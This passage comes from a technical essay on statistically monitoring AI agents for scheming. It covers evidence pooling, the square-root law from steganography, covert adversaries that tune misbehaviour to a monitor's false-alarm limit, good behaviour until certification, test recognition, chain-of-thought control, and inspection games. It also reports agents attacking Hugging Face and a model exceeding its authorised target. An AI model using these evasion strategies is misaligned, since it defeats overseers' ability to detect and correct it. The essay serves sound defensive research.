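Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience, which divides the false discovery rate by the expected length of monitoring. Suppose overseers want at most 10% of reported agents to be innocent, and expect to monitor for 10,000 rounds, with each agent acting once per round. They need an error over patience, α, of at most 0.1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

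To achieve this, the procedure gives each of *K* agents a score, such as the bettor's money in the Shiryaev–Roberts test, and ranks the agents by score. It reports the top *k* agents, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*th highest score is at least *K*/(α*k*). With 10,000 agents, a single suspicious agent needs a score of one billion to be reported, which takes about 500 actions at a flag rate of 5%. If 100 agents look suspicious at once, each needs only ten million, or about 390 actions. The agents need not be independent, but each score must remain a fair bet even for someone who can see all the other agents' records.

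Chen and Li (2019), in *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams*, instead limit the expected share of changed streams among those still running. Their procedure permanently switches off each stream in which it detects a change. A company that suspends every agent it catches might find this limit more useful, because it concerns the agents that the monitor has missed. But the method needs a prior estimate of how likely agents are to turn bad at each point in time, which nobody has for scheming.

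### Session, account or model

All these calculations assume that each agent has one continuous record. In practice, overseers have to decide where a record begins and ends. They could add up evidence over one session, all sessions on a customer's account, or every copy of a model.

Network defenders faced this choice with port scans. The sequential test described earlier keeps a separate record for each outside computer, so a scan spread across many computers leaves little evidence in each record. Suppose 200 computers each try two addresses, and all 400 connections fail. The odds that any given computer is scanning rise only 16-fold, short of the limit of 99, although 400 failures in a single record would be overwhelming evidence.

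Slow scans cause a related problem for rules with a time window. Snort's rule of five addresses in a minute never flags a computer that tries one address an hour. The sequential test counts connections instead of minutes, so a slow scan produces the same total as a fast one, but only if defenders keep the record long enough. For a single day's traffic, Berkeley Lab would have had to keep records on nearly 191,000 outside computers.

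AI agents can spread a campaign in the same way without intending to hide it, because companies run many copies for short periods. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so keeping a separate record for each would have split the evidence about 700 ways. At a flag rate of 5%, a session of 50 actions yields only about 2 nats of evidence on average, which multiplies the odds by about eight.

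Adding up larger records solves this problem but can create the opposite one, dilution, in which innocent actions obscure the evidence. Suppose a model serves 10,000 accounts, each with 20 sessions of 50 actions, for a total of 10 million actions. The table shows how far the misbehaviour stands out from chance, measured as the expected number of extra flags divided by the standard deviation of the innocent flag count.

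| What goes wrong | One session | One account | All copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session has a 20% flag rate | 13.5 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| One account has a 5% flag rate | 2.8 | 12.7 | 0.13 |
| Every copy has a 1.1% flag rate | 0.07 | 0.3 | 32 |

Each problem is easy to detect at one level and almost undetectable at another. Even the 2.8 in the second row is of little use, because about 2,800 innocent sessions out of 200,000 have three or more flags by chance. It is best to add up the record that matches the cause. A malicious customer or a poisoned document affects an account or a session, whereas a flaw from training may affect every copy.

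Overseers can run a test at each of the three levels and give each a third of the false-alarm budget, which means every γ has to be three times as large. In the main example, this adds only 27 actions to the delay, and it covers causes that nobody can predict.

Keeping one record for a whole model is especially useful if all its copies turn bad together, for instance after an update. If 10,000 copies start to scheme at the same moment and each has its own record, an alarm takes about 335 actions per copy, or 3.35 million actions in total. A shared record needs about 335 actions across all the copies, so the alarm can come before most of them have acted once.

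If only some copies change, overseers can add up the CUSUM totals of the separate records. No total falls below zero, so an honest agent's record can't cancel the evidence against another agent, but the small totals of many honest agents still add noise. Halme and Koivunen describe this method and note that it works even if the changes happen at different times. They also simulated 100 streams in which 1, 25, 50 or all 100 changed, with the same total evidence in each case. Methods designed for few changed streams had the shortest detection delays when only one changed, but lost this advantage as more changed.

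Dilution is particularly serious when an attacker picks a few important targets. *Sequential Defense Against Random and Intentional Attacks in Complex Networks* (Chen and Cheng, 2015) studies a network in which each node reports only whether it detects an attack on itself. A central computer combines the reports with a sequential probability ratio test. Most nodes do not detect an attack on a few others, so their reports weaken the evidence for an alarm. The proposed method therefore collects reports from the best-connected nodes first, because losing those would do the most damage. AI overseers could similarly keep a separate record for agents with access to model weights or security systems, so that millions of routine tasks don't dilute it.

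An alarm for a whole model does not identify the sessions responsible. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that identifying which streams have changed can take more evidence than establishing that something has changed. After such an alarm, responders would have to choose between suspending the model everywhere and searching a huge record while it keeps running.

### The square-root law

The effect of dilution follows a simple rule. Suppose overseers count flags over *n* actions, and the monitor flags innocent actions at a rate *f*. The count then averages *nf* and has a standard deviation of √(*nf*(1 − *f*)). If *m* of the actions are bad, and each is more likely to raise a flag by an amount *δ*, they add *mδ* flags on average. For this excess to equal three standard deviations, the number of bad actions has to be

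*m* = 3√(*nf*(1 − *f*)) / *δ*.

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 10,000, the number of false flags averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. If each bad action raises the chance of a flag by 0.5, it takes about 60 bad actions to add 30 flags, or three standard deviations. Over a million actions the standard deviation is about 100, so it takes about 600 bad actions to add three standard deviations.

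| Actions in the record | Bad actions needed | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 600 | 0.06% |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 0.006% |

An alarm set at three standard deviations has a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 700, and it goes off only about half the time when the number of bad actions matches the table. A 90% chance of an alarm requires roughly 40% more bad actions. A stricter limit on false alarms also raises the number needed, but that number still grows with the square root of *n*.

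The table shows that a hundred times as much activity lets ten times as many bad actions go unnoticed, but those actions make up only a tenth as large a share of the total. An agent that misbehaves in any fixed share of its actions will therefore eventually stand out.

The kind of harm determines which reading matters. The pessimistic reading applies to any campaign that needs a fixed number of bad actions. If a theft takes 200, a count over 10,000 actions will almost certainly reveal it, but a count over a million probably won't. The optimistic reading applies when the damage depends on the share of actions that are bad, as it would if a model quietly spoiled some of the research it was helping with. Its overseers could, in theory, detect as small a share as they liked by collecting more data.

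### Hidden messages in many pictures

The same law appears in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking files. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker considers an investigator who seizes a computer with thousands of pictures. The detector for hidden data often gives false alarms, so testing every picture will produce suspicious results even if the owner is innocent. The investigator therefore has to combine the results into one verdict on the whole collection. Ker found that, under fairly general conditions, the amount of data that can stay hidden grows only with the square root of the number of pictures.

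Ker tested this with a library of 14,000 photographs, in batches of up to 4,000. A detector that judged one picture at a time had a false-positive rate of about 2 in 10,000 when it caught half of the pictures with the most hidden data. Combining results across pictures allowed reliable detection of far smaller amounts of data. Once a batch was large enough for detection to work, adding a few more pictures sharply reduced false alarms.

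Ker compared three ways of combining results across pictures and found that the choice mattered. The three were counting the pictures with a positive result, averaging the results, and a likelihood ratio test. Averaging worked less well when the detector occasionally produced extreme values for innocent pictures. Counting avoids this problem because each picture adds at most one to the total. Overseers who add up a monitor's raw scores face the same problem and could limit it by capping each score.

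A theorem in Ker (2010), *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, fits flagged actions almost exactly. It concerns *n* independent bits, each with one probability of being 1 if innocent and another if altered. If the number of altered bits grows faster than √*n*, a simple count of the 1s can detect them as reliably as desired, but if it grows more slowly, every detector fails as *n* increases. A more sophisticated test of the same flags can therefore improve on a count only by a constant factor.

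This is because the average evidence per action is roughly proportional to the square of the share of bad actions, *m*/*n*, as in the repeated games described earlier. The total evidence over *n* actions is then roughly proportional to *m*²/*n*, which stays constant when *m* grows in proportion to √*n*.

The law does not hold in some models of steganography, where the hidden amount grows in direct proportion to *n* (*Reliable Deniable Communication*, 2013). According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, this happens when the hidden data imitate innocent files perfectly, which is unlikely in practice because nobody knows the statistics of real pictures well enough. For an AI monitor, perfect imitation means that *δ* is zero, so the formula gives no finite *m* and no amount of pooling helps.

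### When the innocent rate is only roughly known

The square-root law assumes that overseers know the innocent flag rate exactly. Ker found that small errors in the equivalent figure could make the pooled tests unreliable. On average, the picture detector slightly overestimated or underestimated hidden data, by an amount that varied with the type of picture. This bias was only 0.00018 of a picture's capacity for the main library, but 0.005 or more for some other types. A bias of that size looks exactly like a small message in every picture, so large batches of innocent pictures set off false alarms.

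The same thing happens with flags. Suppose overseers know only that innocent agents have between 0.9% and 1.1% of their actions flagged. To avoid blaming innocent agents, they have to assume 1.1%. If the true rate is 1%, bad actions can add flags equal to 0.1% of all actions without raising suspicion. At *δ* = 0.5, that allows 2,000 bad actions in a million and 200,000 in 100 million, compared with 600 and 6,000 in the table. The share of actions that can be bad without detection stops shrinking at 0.2%, so the optimistic reading of the square-root law no longer holds.

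In this example, uncertainty about the innocent rate outweighs chance variation once the record exceeds about 90,000 actions. Beyond that, overseers gain more from measuring the innocent rate better than from adding data. Ker suggested either training the detector on the right type of picture, which removed the bias, or allowing for the largest plausible bias and accepting that small messages would go undetected.

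### Rare actions with high scores

A stricter threshold can reduce the number of bad actions that stay hidden. In the formula, *m* depends on √*f* divided by *δ*, so the stricter threshold helps if it cuts the square root of the false-positive rate by a larger factor than it cuts the detection rate. The next table extends the earlier bell-curve extrapolation from METR's best result on reward hacking. It shows how many bad actions in a million produce an excess of three standard deviations.

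| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Innocent flags in a million actions | Bad actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 50,000 | 800 |
| 1% | 67% | 10,000 | 450 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 0.01% | 17% | 100 | 175 |
| 0.001% | 7% | 10 | 140 |

The loosest threshold gave the most evidence when every action was an attempt, but the strictest gives the most here, where bad actions are thinly spread among innocent ones. The best threshold therefore depends on whose record overseers add up. A loose threshold suits a single suspicious session, while a strict one suits a whole model's record.

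Overseers usually do not know how rare or how conspicuous the bad actions are, so they cannot pick the threshold in advance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, solve this with an idea from the statistician John Tukey. Tukey gave the example of a psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. He suggested measuring the excess of significant results over the number expected by chance in standard deviations, as the count of flags does. Donoho and Jin calculate this excess at every threshold in a range and use the largest value, a method called higher criticism.

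Trying many thresholds makes a large excess more likely to arise by chance. For a million innocent actions, the largest excess is typically around 2.3 standard deviations in theory, so the alarm limit has to be higher, though only modestly, than for one threshold fixed in advance.

Donoho and Jin also describe what no test can detect. They assume that the scores of innocent actions follow a bell curve and those of bad actions follow the same curve, shifted upwards. If there are many more bad actions than the square root of the number of actions, even a small shift is detectable. If there are fewer, the shift has to exceed a minimum that increases as bad actions become rarer. For a million actions, their formula gives a minimum of about 1.9 standard deviations if 178 are bad and 2.6 if 32 are. These limits are for extremely large records, and with a million actions the shift would have to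 be larger in practice. Above the minimum, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test does, and using it doesn't require knowing the number of bad actions or the size of the shift.

The most informative threshold is often well above the average score of the bad actions. At high scores both kinds of action become rare, but innocent ones become rare faster. Overseers can use such a threshold only if they have finely graded scores and a large set of carefully checked innocent records.

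## Agents that adapt to the monitor

Lorden's formula treats the agent's conduct as fixed. In the main example, the monitor flags 5% of a scheming agent's actions, whatever limit the overseers choose. An adaptive attacker chooses its conduct based on what it knows about the monitor. It may misbehave more mildly when overseers tolerate fewer false alarms, or behave well until they stop monitoring. Either response breaks some of the guarantees described so far, but overseers who keep monitoring can still keep down the number of bad events.

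### Milder misbehaviour under a tighter limit

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study a signal that fluctuates at random, with no trend, as long as the agent is innocent. Once the agent misbehaves, the signal also drifts upwards by *μ* per unit of time. The detector is CUSUM, already tuned to the right value of *μ*. With a limit of *h*, its time to false alarm is

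γ = (2/*μ*²)(e^*h* − *h* − 1)

and its average detection delay is

(2/*μ*²)(e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1).

If *μ* stays the same while γ grows, the delay grows like ln γ, as Lorden found. Ramtin and colleagues instead let *μ* shrink as γ grows. The delay then depends on the product γ*μ*²:

- If the product grows without limit, the delay is about (2/*μ*²) ln(γ*μ*²), far shorter than γ.
- If it settles at a constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ, for example 56% when the constant is 1.
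- If it shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ itself.

A detection delay of γ makes the monitor useless, because a false alarm would have come just as soon. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to γ.

Milder misbehaviour also does less harm per unit of time. If that harm is proportional to the drift, the total harm before the alarm is proportional to the drift multiplied by the delay. The table applies the two formulas with γ set to one million.

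| Drift (*μ*) | Average delay | Total harm before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.0033 | 233,000 | 770 |
| 0.001 | 564,000 | 564 |
| 0.0001 | 937,000 | 94 |

The harm peaks at about 0.77√γ. The square root arises for the same reason as in the law for hidden messages. After a time *t*, the drift has added *μt* to the signal, while random fluctuations have a standard deviation of √*t*. The drift can be distinguished from the fluctuations once *t* is well above 1/*μ*², and by then the harm is at least 1/*μ*. A weaker drift therefore does more total harm, until 1/*μ*² gets close to γ and a false alarm would end the campaign anyway.

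*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves similar results for separate observations, which are more like an agent's actions. Here the delay depends on the product of γ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If this product stays bounded as γ grows, the delay grows in proportion to γ.

Their main example uses scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If misbehaviour raises the average score by *μ*, the divergence is *μ*²/2, so an attacker is covert when *μ* is no larger than about 1/√γ. If misbehaviour instead adds *σ*² to the variance of the scores, the divergence is about *σ*⁴/4, so *σ*² must also be no larger than about 1/√γ. In both cases, harm proportional to the deviation can reach the order of √γ.

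In the main example, the same approximation gives a worst case of about 77 extra flags, spread over about 233,000 actions. An agent with a fixed flag rate of 5% adds only about nine extra flags before the alarm.

This makes a strict limit more harmful than it appeared in the earlier example of 10,000 agents. There, overseers raised γ from one million to ten billion per agent, and the delay grew by only two-thirds. Against an attacker who adapts to the new limit, the same change allows a hundred times as much harm per agent. The theorem also favors the defender, because it assumes that the detector knows the size of the deviation in advance.

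### What a covert attacker would need

The √γ result assumes that half the deviation does half the harm. If half the deviation did only a quarter of the harm, total harm would be proportional to *μ*² times the delay. For the first three rows of the table, that gives 24, 15 and 6, so milder misbehaviour would do less harm in total. An agent can spoil research a little at a time, but some harms, such as gaining administrator access, cannot be divided at all.

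To choose the best drift, the attacker also has to know γ. Overseers can keep γ secret, but this gives only limited protection. By the same formulas, an attacker who assumes a γ that is 100 times too high still does about 35% of the maximum harm, and one who assumes a γ that is 100 times too low does about 42%.

Finally, the attacker needs time to do harm. If one unit of time is one action and overseers replace the agent after 1,500 actions, the agent's expected harm is at most about 150, whatever drift it chooses. But if the replacement is a copy of the same model and starts with a clean record, it can do as much harm again.

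### Good behaviour until the certificate

Many safety tests end with a decision to release the system. An attacker who knows this can wait until release to misbehave, so it does not need to keep its misbehavior mild. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, by Inderjeet Singh of Fujitsu Research of Europe, calculates the effect of this strategy. Singh's attacker is an outsider who can tamper with what an agent sees, but the argument also applies when the agent itself is the attacker.

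Suppose a test issues a certificate that nobody can withdraw, and the system then carries out *H* tasks without inspection. An innocent system gets the certificate with probability *c*. Each task goes wrong with probability *p* if the system is innocent and with a higher probability *v* if the attacker is active. The attacker does nothing until it sees the certificate and is active from then on. The proof takes three steps:

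1. Before the certificate, everything the evaluator observes has the same probabilities as for an innocent system, so the attacked system also passes with probability *c*.
2. After the certificate, each task adds *v* − *p* bad events on average, compared with an innocent system.
3. Over *H* tasks, the expected excess is therefore *cH*(*v* − *p*).

This formula depends on the test only through *c*, the chance that an innocent system passes. With *c* = 95%, *v* = 50%, *p* = 1% and 10,000 tasks, the expected excess is 4,655 bad events. A longer or more sophisticated test with the same *c* gives the same number. An evaluator could reduce it by certifying fewer innocent systems, but a test that every system fails is useless.

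The test's statistics still correctly describe the system's behaviour during the test. Singh compares the attacker to the devices that made some cars meet emissions limits under test and exceed them on the road.

The theorem requires the attacked system to imitate an innocent one perfectly in everything the evaluator observes, not only in the average rate of bad events. For a scheming agent, this could include its written reasoning and internal activations, which would make imitation harder than if the evaluator observed only its actions.

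Singh tested the effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. The system earned a certificate in all 48 test runs. Singh then continued each run twice with the same four banking tasks, once with an active attacker and once without. The system broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with the attacker. Without the attacker, it broke none in 191 tasks, and one more task timed out. If the time-out is counted as a violation, the attack added 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

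Some developers already monitor models after release. OpenAI says that it monitors for misalignment whenever customers use its model GPT-6 Astra with tools, and that this takes significant computing power. Singh points out that Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market.

### A guarantee that survives a known monitor

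Continued monitoring gives a guarantee only if overseers act on the results. Singh analyses a monitor that counts bad events during deployment and permanently stops the system when the evidence is strong enough. The overseers choose a reference rate *p*₀ that is at least as high as the innocent rate. They then split a stake evenly among *H* bets, each on a different rate between *p*₀ and 1, and stop the system when the total reaches 1/α times the original stake.

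The total is an e-process, so the chance of ever stopping an innocent system within *H* tasks is at most α. The new result concerns attackers. For *H* of at least 8, the number of bad events beyond *p*₀ times the number of tasks done never exceeds

√(½*H*(ln(*H*/α) + *ε*)) + 1, where *ε* = (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀).

This holds in every possible run, even if the attacker knows the monitor's rule and can see its current score.

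The proof uses the record, not the attacker's plan. Suppose *t* tasks have passed without an alarm, and the number of bad events is *x* above the reference. One of the *H* bets is on a rate very close to the observed one, and it has grown by a factor of at least about e^(2*x*²/*t*). That factor must be below *H*/α, because otherwise this bet alone would have triggered the alarm, so *x* is below about √(½*t* ln(*H*/α)). The term *ε* allows for the gap between the observed rate and the nearest bet, and the final 1 is for the event that triggers the alarm. An attacker who knows the score can choose when to cause bad events, but cannot cause more of them without raising the score.

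With *p*₀ = 1% and α = 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 453 excess events in 10,000 tasks and 4,770 in a million. An unwatched attacker who makes half of all tasks go wrong would cause 4,900 and 490,000. The monitored excess grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, so it falls from 4.5% of tasks to 0.5%. A covert attacker's harm can grow with γ at about the same rate, so a better test probably could not lower the limit by much.

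Spreading the bets across different rates is essential. Singh also analyses a monitor that bets only on a rate of 88%, with a reference rate of 22.5%. Its evidence shrinks on average when the true rate is below about 58%, so an attacker who stays in that range can cause excess events in proportion to the number of tasks. Over 100 tasks, the best possible attack causes 35.2 excess events under the single bet and 13.7 under the mixture.

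### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee depends on a trusted count of bad events. AgentDojo can provide one because a program checks each task's final state and the attacker cannot alter the result. Most AI monitors produce only flags. If overseers count these flags, the theorem limits the number of excess flags but places no limit on misbehaviour that the monitor never flags.

The system also has to stay stopped. If an agent does 10,000 tasks in 100 sessions and each session starts with a new score, the limit is about 44 excess events per session, or nearly 4,400 in total, compared with 453 for a single score. Overseers who restart a stopped agent with a clean record also give it a new allowance of excess events.

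A third gap comes from uncertainty about innocent behaviour. An attacker can always raise the rate of bad events from the innocent rate to the reference rate *p*₀ without adding to the excess. For AgentDojo, Singh had 20 innocent tasks without a violation. This is too few to exclude a true rate of 16.8%, so Singh used 16.8% as the reference. Over 10,000 tasks, an attacker could then cause 1,680 violations without adding to the excess, even if an innocent system never caused any.

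The theorem also allows at least one bad event before the alarm, so an action that could be catastrophic still needs a check before it runs.

### The live trial

Singh tested the monitor on live AgentDojo runs of 24 tasks each. The attacker knew the exact rule and could see the current score. The table gives averages over 48 matched runs.

| Monitoring | Violations per run |
|---|---|
| None | 12.00 |
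| Bet on a single rate | 4.71 |
| Mixture of bets | 3.81 |

The mixture monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs. Neither monitor raised an alarm in the 48 runs without an attack, but 48 runs are again too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. The two monitors differed by 0.90 violations (95% interval 0.42 to 1.35), so the mixture's advantage is probably real but fairly small over such a short horizon.

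Ending runs early accounts for roughly 70% of the reduction in violations. The average number of tasks per run fell from 24 to 12.21, which would have produced about 6.1 violations at the unmonitored rate of one every two tasks. The rest of the reduction came from a lower violation rate while the system was running, 31% instead of 50%. The monitor is meant to end compromised runs, but this also ends the useful work in them, so overseers would need another system to take over.

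### Why a clean test record is weak evidence

Singh's theorem describes the worst case. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* addresses how much a clean test record should reassure overseers who are unsure whether a model is scheming. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are scheming. In behavioural red-teaming, testers search hard for situations in which a model does something very bad, and its developer releases the model if the testers find nothing alarming.

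The argument uses the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio applied to the whole test record. Here it is the probability of the record if the model is not scheming, divided by its probability if the model is. Suppose a developer wants to release 90% of innocent models but only 5% of scheming ones. A pass then has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.05 = 18, or about 20. If the developer initially puts the chance that the model is scheming at 20%, this policy leaves a 1% chance of releasing a scheming model.

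Redwood Research thinks that behavioural red-teaming might provide a factor of 2, but that even a factor of 10 would be very hard to reach. Starting from the same 20%, a factor of 2 lowers the probability of scheming only to 11%. A method that gives the right answer 90% of the time has a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which lowers the probability to 2.7%. Reaching 2.7% therefore requires 90% confidence that the method works on a model that may be trying to defeat it.

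More tests do not necessarily help. If a scheming model has a probability *u* of behaving well throughout testing, a clean record has a Bayes factor of at most 1/*u* in favour of the model not scheming. For example, if there is an even chance that a scheming model can recognise every test of a certain style and behave well on all of them, a thousand clean results in that style have a Bayes factor of at most 2, because the misses have a common cause, as they do with the half-blind monitor.

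After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. This is strong evidence that the newer model behaves better in that kind of test, but much weaker evidence against scheming, since a scheming model that recognised the test would also score 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

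A test that finds bad behaviour can be much more informative than one that finds none. Redwood Research thinks the weakest scheming models may be careless enough for simple tests to catch, and calls this a huge win. But some bad results are ambiguous, and testers who search hard enough with automated methods will probably find bad behaviour in any model.

For these reasons Redwood Research recommends some behavioural red-teaming but opposes relying on it to show that a model is safe. It has more confidence in arguments that a model cannot do serious harm, or that safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to. The mixture monitor fits the second kind of argument, because its guarantee doesn't require overseers to know the model's goals.

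### Can models recognise a test?

The Bayes-factor argument is strongest if models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

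These scores are far from perfect, so an agent that wanted to misbehave only outside tests would sometimes confuse tests with real use. If its judgements follow bell curves, an agent with a score of 89% that mistakes only one test in 1,000 for real use also has to pass up about 91% of real opportunities to misbehave. Large numbers of varied tests therefore still have some value, though they would have less if models continue to improve.

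Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, but deliberately did not measure whether models then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one of 25 models that found only five whose compliance with requests changed by more than 1% in this way. Another found that models' explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. These results are evidence against the most pessimistic view. But most of the models studied had no secret goal, and the Bayes factor depends on what a scheming model would do.

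Evaluators cannot rely on models to say when they suspect a test. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 shows significant rates of test awareness but does not always put it into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### How closely real agents fit the theorems

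The theorems assume attackers have information that real agents may lack. The covert attacker knows γ, and Singh's attacker sees when the certificate arrives. Agents rarely get such information directly, but they may be able to infer it. In another of Singh's experiments, a language model controlled the attack without being told when the assessment ended. Before each task, it saw only a hint about whether the assessment was still running, and the hint was correct 80% of the time.

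With useful hints, the model's average estimate that the assessment was over rose from 7% during the assessment to 74% afterwards. With meaningless hints, it rose from 14% to 49% because time had passed. The useful hints increased violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per run. Some outcomes were missing, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the increase could have been due to chance. Still, overseers should not depend on hiding the end of a test, and they have little need to, because the mixture monitor's guarantee holds without secrecy.

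An adaptive attacker also has to control what the monitor sees. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that models could often keep an action to a rate they were given, but failed when they had to work out the rate without help. Success required written reasoning that a monitor could read.

That safeguard works only if the reasoning remains informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of whether 13 models could follow instructions about their written reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. None complied more than 15.4% of the time, and telling the models that they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI took this as a sign that models would also struggle to hide their reasoning from monitors, but warned that the limitation might not last.

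The assumption that agents cannot control their written reasoning held for about six months, and safety arguments that rely on it are now out of date. The news site Forkast, citing the system card of September 2026, gives a control rate of 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, but that doesn't show that greater control is the cause. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the link between control and monitorability as an open question, though it cites a study in which models with more control were more likely to obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. Following a style instruction is also much easier than keeping a monitor's running score below an unknown limit.

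Lack of memory across sessions also hinders some strategies. An agent can respond to its accumulated score only if it has a record of what it did before, and many agents start each session without one. In Singh's experiments, the models that controlled attacks kept no memory of their own. They received a summary of earlier tasks from outside, but still sometimes got totals wrong or forgot that a certificate had been issued. The agents in the July breach got around this limitation with a shared message board, so overseers should check what agents can leave for one another.

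Waiting for a certificate needs much less memory, because the agent only has to recognise its current situation. Redwood Research notes that a scheming model could reach the same decision from scratch each time, but only if it reasoned well and very reliably. One lapse during testing could expose it. Tests are therefore most likely to catch scheming models that reason inconsistently, and a clean record becomes less reassuring as models become more reliable.

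## Inspection games and deterrence

The guarantees against adaptive agents hold whatever the agent wants. But an agent that weighs consequences may decide not to misbehave, and then a monitor helps even if it never catches anything. The overseers choose a threshold and the agent decides whether to make an attempt, in a game where each side's best move depends on the other's.

### When an attempt is not worth the risk

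Suppose an agent gains *G* if its campaign succeeds and loses *C* if overseers catch it first. If *P* is the chance that the catch comes first, the campaign pays on average only if

(1 − *P*)*G* > *PC*.

Overseers therefore deter the agent when *P* is higher than *G*/(*G* + *C*). The odds that the agent is caught before it succeeds are *d* to (1 − *d*)*s*, so a campaign of repeated attempts is worthwhile for the agent only if (1 − *d*)*sG* > *dC*. The same condition applies to a single attempt, so an agent willing to try a hundred times is as hard to deter as one that will try only once. With *d* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.01, the monitor deters any agent that stands to gain less than 11 times what it could lose. With *d* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1, the potential loss must be about ten times the gain to deter the agent.

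An agent may lose little by being caught. Suppose success is worth as much to it as 100 more days of operation and, if caught, it loses only the days it has left. If it expects to run for another 900 days, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. With 100 days left, the chance must be 50%, and with one day left, because it expects its developer to replace it tomorrow, 99%. If the loss *C* is zero, only a monitor that never fails can deter it.

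False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honest conduct costly too. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, set the gain from an undetected violation at 1, the cost of a detected one at *b* and the cost of a false alarm at *h*. If a test has a detection rate *D* and a false-alarm rate α, honest conduct earns −*h*α on average and a violation earns (1 − *D*) − *bD*. Honesty pays better if

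*D* > (1 + *h*α)/(1 + *b*).

If false alarms are as costly and as frequent as true ones, no penalty deters anyone.

The next table applies this condition to the earlier extrapolation from METR's best result on reward hacking, on the assumption that every unflagged attempt succeeds. It leaves out the small effect of false alarms.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
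|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 67% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 17% | 4.9 |
| 0.001% | 7% | 13 |

Deterrence could therefore partly make up for the detection lost to a small alarm budget. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor misses five attempts in six, but it still deters an agent that would lose more than five times as much if caught as it could gain by succeeding.

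### One inspection for two periods

Overseers can rarely examine everything closely, so they also have to decide when to look. Game theorists first studied this problem for arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

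The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. The violator may violate once, and can see whether the inspector has come. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. The violator earns 1 for an uncaught violation, −1 for a caught one and 0 for not violating. The table shows the violator's payoff for each combination of the two players' first-period choices.

| | Violator waits | Violator violates |
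|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | 1 | −1 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | 0 | 1 |

The top left entry is 1 because the inspector has no inspections left for the second period, so the violator can violate safely then. The entry below it is 0 because the violator knows an inspection is coming and does not violate.

If the inspector inspects first with probability *p*, the violator earns *p* on average by waiting and 1 − 2*p* by violating at once. Both options earn 1/3 when *p* = 1/3. At any other value of *p*, one of them earns more than 1/3. If the inspector decides by flipping a fair coin, for example, the violator waits and earns 1/2 on average.

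A fixed schedule is much worse for the inspector. A violator who knows the inspection always comes first will wait, and one who knows it always comes second will violate at once. In both cases the violator earns 1, three times as much as against the best random schedule.

Much of the violator's advantage comes from seeing when the inspection happens. If inspections were secret, the inspector could choose between the two periods by flipping a fair coin. Any violation would be as likely to earn the violator −1 as 1, so the value of the game would fall from 1/3 to zero. Overseers who audit a random sample of an agent's work should therefore avoid revealing when an audit has taken place.

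*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the game for any number of periods and inspections, and for any penalty *b*. With ten periods, three inspections and one intended violation, the violator earns 0.70 if a catch only ends the game, 0.48 if *b* = 1 and 0.04 if *b* = 9. However large the penalty, the violator still earns more than zero, because there is always a chance that the inspections run out early.

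The inspector's best probabilities also do not depend on how many violations the violator intends or has already got away with, provided that the penalty is proportional to what each violation would have earned. This helps overseers, who do not know how many violations they have missed. But the model assumes perfect inspections, and no AI monitor is close to perfect.

### Announcing the odds

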